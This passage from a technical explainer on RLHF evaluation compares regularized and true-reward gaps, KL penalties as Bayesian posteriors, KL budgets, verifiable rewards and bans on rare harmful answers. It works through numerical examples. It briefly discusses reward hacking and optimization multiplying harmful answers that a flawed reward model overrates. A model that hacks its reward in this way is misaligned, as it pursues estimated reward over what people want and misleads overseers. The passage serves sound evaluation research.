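which is π*_β. In the first sleep example, π_ref gives the short answer 80% of the time and the long one 20%, with rewards 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the long answer is good enough with probability 1 and the short one with probability 0.135. The posterior probability of the long answer is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135), or 64.9%, as in the table in the first section. A developer could also reach this distribution without training, by drawing responses from π_ref and keeping each one with probability P(O | x,a). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for the whole sequence of steps that an agent takes.

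Under this interpretation, the regularized gap measures inference error. The gap equals β times the policy's KL divergence from the posterior, π*_β. Liu observes that reaching a gap of ε is therefore the same problem as learning the posterior to a KL accuracy of ε/β. Korbak and colleagues value separating the choice of a target distribution from its approximation. The regularized gap measures only how good the approximation is, so a small gap is not evidence that π*_β was a good target.

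The coefficient β sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update, while a weak one corresponds to treating the evidence almost as absolute truth. With Bradley–Terry rewards, setting β = 0.1 means treating a 60% preference among labelers as ten independent observations, each favoring the preferred response with odds of 1.5 to 1. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

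A Bayesian posterior usually sharpens as data accumulate, but π*_β is defined with r* already known, so it stays equally spread out however many comparisons the developer collects. Its spread therefore doesn't describe uncertainty about which response is best.

Adding that uncertainty leads to a surprising result. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) averages the probability of O over the possible rewards of a response. The posterior then uses an effective reward of

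β·log E[exp(r/β)],

which is never below the mean reward, by Jensen's inequality. Suppose one answer certainly has a reward of 0.9, while another is equally likely to have a reward of 0 or 1. At β = 0.1, the effective reward of the uncertain answer is 0.93, so the learner prefers it although its mean is only 0.5. A pessimistic learner would do the opposite. Averaging the possible rewards before exponentiating avoids the problem, and this is what a learner does when it maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty. But the developer has then chosen the objective on other grounds, and Bayes' rule no longer justifies it.

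The gap also depends on the choice of divergence. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) defines the optimum and the gap for a family of penalties. In the sleep example at β = 0.5, replacing KL with the χ² divergence from the section on fixed datasets lowers the optimal probability of the long answer from 65% to 52%. A policy can therefore have no gap under one penalty and a positive gap under another, even with the same reward, reference and β. The Bayesian interpretation is a reason to prefer KL, because the KL optimum has the form of a posterior, but it does not determine β.

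### Targets between the two

Misra and colleagues use π*_β as their benchmark, but they care about the unregularized cost of users' edits. Their theorems in the main text use the regularized gap, and an appendix defines the unregularized version. They also have an unusual reason to aim for π*_β. They assume that, for a known β, the probability that a user changes draft y into y′, divided by the probability of the reverse change, equals π*_β(y′)/π*_β(y). So if drafts come from π*_β, a round of editing leaves their distribution unchanged. Under this assumption, β is a property of the users, which answers the objection that nothing determines its value. But π*_β depends on π_ref, so the assumption makes users' edits depend on a model they may know nothing about.

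A small example in the paper's appendix shows that a learner can match this target perfectly and still incur avoidable editing costs. The reference policy produces ten possible drafts equally often. Suppose that, whichever draft the user receives, they end up with a favorite version 55% of the time and each of the other nine 5% of the time, and that any change costs 1. The assumption then holds for β ≈ 0.21. The regularized optimum, π*_β, gives the favorite 55% of the time, at an average cost of 0.675. Always giving the favorite would cost 0.45 on average, a third less.

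Developers can instead compare the learned policy's true reward with that of every policy the data cover well, as Huang and colleagues do. This measure contains no β, and its standard is how well a learner can do with the available evidence. It doesn't penalize a policy for missing excellent answers that the data omit, and it leaves out whatever the labelers failed to notice.

Improvement over the reference, J(π̂) − J(π_ref), is easier to measure, since people can rate answers from both models. However, a model that improves only slightly meets this standard even if a much better one was achievable.

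A fixed KL budget removes the conflict between the two main measures. Suppose a developer allows a divergence of κ, and the learned policy uses all of it. The best policy within the budget is π*_β for the β at which KL(π*_β‖π_ref) = κ. Both policies incur the same penalty, which cancels in the conversion formula from the second section:

J(π*_β) − J(π̂) = J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) = β·KL(π̂‖π*_β).

At equal divergence, the true-reward gap equals the regularized gap. It can't be negative, and for small reward errors it shrinks with the square of the error. In the three-answer example, the regularized optimum at β = 0.5 has a divergence of κ = 0.072. At that divergence, a reward model that overrates the false medical claim by 0.2 causes a true-reward loss of about 0.00016, and one that overrates it by 0.02 causes a loss of about 0.0000013. The slow 1/√n rate in earlier sections came from comparing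 policies with different divergences.

The KL budget κ is as hard to justify as the penalty coefficient β, and KL is still a poor measure of danger. But a fixed budget allows fair comparisons between methods. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites a finding that, at the same KL divergence, explicit KL penalties achieve higher estimated reward than early stopping but no higher true reward.

### A task with a reliable checker

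Suppose a program reliably checks answers to mathematics problems and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reference policy solves each problem 1% of the time, and β = 0.25.

| Policy | Success rate | Regularized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reference π_ref | 1% | 0.097 |
| Regularized optimum π*_β | 36% | 0 |
| Reference restricted to correct answers | 100% | 0.259 |

The regularized gap ranks the untrained model above one that never makes a mistake, so true reward is the right measure here. There is no need to restrict the comparator to policies near the reference.

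The true reward still has to match how people use the model. Suppose one model solves every problem with probability 0.5 on each independent attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a true value of 0.5. If users can check ten attempts per problem, the first model solves 99.9% of the problems and the second still solves 50%, so the developer should score success within ten attempts. A KL budget would constrain this score without improving it, but the divergence is still a useful warning that the model may be losing other skills.

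### Open-ended chat

The true-reward gap compares a policy with the best response. When the reward is learned, no dataset can support that standard, because the best response may never appear in the data. The measure also favors whatever impresses labelers. The regularized gap offers some protection for fluency and variety, but it also preserves false claims that the reference policy tends to repeat, and its results depend on a value of β that nobody can justify precisely.

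Human-rated improvement over the reference policy at a stated KL divergence is a better target, because developers can observe both the improvement and the divergence. If two methods reach the same human rating, the one with the smaller divergence has made fewer changes that raters might have missed. This is a reason to prefer it even without assigning a numerical penalty to those changes.

Wang and colleagues define true reward as an average over users with different preferences, so it can rise even when some users get worse answers. If an update improves answers by 0.1 for 90% of users and worsens them by 0.8 for the rest, the average rises by 0.01. The KL penalty doesn't address this, because it doesn't distinguish between users. To show these losses, developers have to report results for separate groups.

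### A rare answer that does severe harm

Suppose one in a million of a model's responses gives instructions that could kill someone, and developers value that harm at −1,000. These responses lower expected reward by 0.001, so a gain of 0.01 from better tone outweighs them. The true-reward measure permits this trade, but people might not accept it. The measure also requires a numerical value for the harm, which comparisons can't supply. The reference policy's low probability for such answers is useful evidence, but their frequency can still rise by a large factor when the regularized gap is small, as the previous section showed.

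A separate limit on the probability of harmful answers is more suitable. Korbak and colleagues describe one such limit, a ban on curse words, with the target distribution π_ref(a|x)·b(a)/Z(x), where b is 0 for a forbidden response and 1 otherwise (the paper swaps these values by mistake). If π_ref gives forbidden responses with probability p, the ban adds a KL divergence of only log(1/(1 − p)), or about 0.0001 when p is one in 10,000. A developer can apply the ban first and then optimize reward among the remaining responses.

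The ban only stops harmful answers that the detector catches. If r̂ overrates a kind of harmful answer by 1 and the detector misses it, optimization at β = 0.1 can multiply the odds of that kind of answer by about 22,000. Ordinary sampling is a weak check, because developers would need about 3 million responses, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. They therefore also need to search for failures deliberately, and to repeat those tests after optimization.

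### Reading a theorem before relying on it

Misra and colleagues' theorem on training with DPO from user edits shows what to look for.

- The objective: the theorem bounds the regularized gap, so a claim about editing costs takes another step. The proof supplies one, because it also bounds the average total variation distance from π*_β. If that distance is ε, the plain cost is at most 2ε times the largest possible cost above that of π*_β.
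- The comparator: it is π*_β. As the example with ten drafts showed, matching it can leave many edits avoidable.
- The dependence on β: the main text gives a factor of 1/β², but the full version in the appendix grows exponentially in 1/β. If β·|log(π/π_ref)| is at most 1 and β = 0.1, the factor that contains β is about 9,000 in the main text and about 2 × 10¹⁷ in the appendix. The appendix is consistent with the model of users' edits, whereas the main text drops a 1/β from the preference formula.
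- The coverage constant: it must hold for every policy in the class. The required sample size is proportional to this constant in the main text and to its square in the appendix. For a constant of 100, the difference is another factor of 100.
- The reward assumption: the condition on users' edits implies Bradley–Terry preferences, and the policy class has to contain π*_β. If either assumption fails, more data may not close the gap.

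It also helps to put one's own numbers into the bound and apply the R²/(8β) test from the second section.

### What to measure in an experiment

Developers should score the policy they plan to release, including its sampling method. Misra and colleagues' theorems concern policies that sample their responses, but in their experiments every model generated text greedily, taking the most likely next token. The experiments used a language model as a simulated user and measured success by edit distance. On summaries for users who applied all of their preferences, the average edit distance, relative to length, was 0.95 before training and 1.08 after DPO. Adding a supervised loss to DPO reduced it to 0.21. DPO alone had therefore made these summaries worse, which the training loss couldn't have shown.

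A model can win most comparisons against the reference and still have a lower average true reward. Suppose its answers are better than the reference's by 3 Bradley–Terry units on 60% of prompts and worse by 10 on the rest. It wins about 57% of comparisons, but its average reward is 2.2 units lower. Ratings on an absolute scale, or separate win rates for different kinds of prompts, can reveal the losses.

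An experiment that compares methods should report human ratings, estimated reward and KL divergence at several points during training, not only at the point where each method looks best. The ratings should come from people whose judgments did not train the reward model. Plotting the ratings against KL divergence lets readers compare methods at equal KL and can reveal reward hacking. Several responses to each prompt are enough to measure variety, but severe failures should be counted separately.
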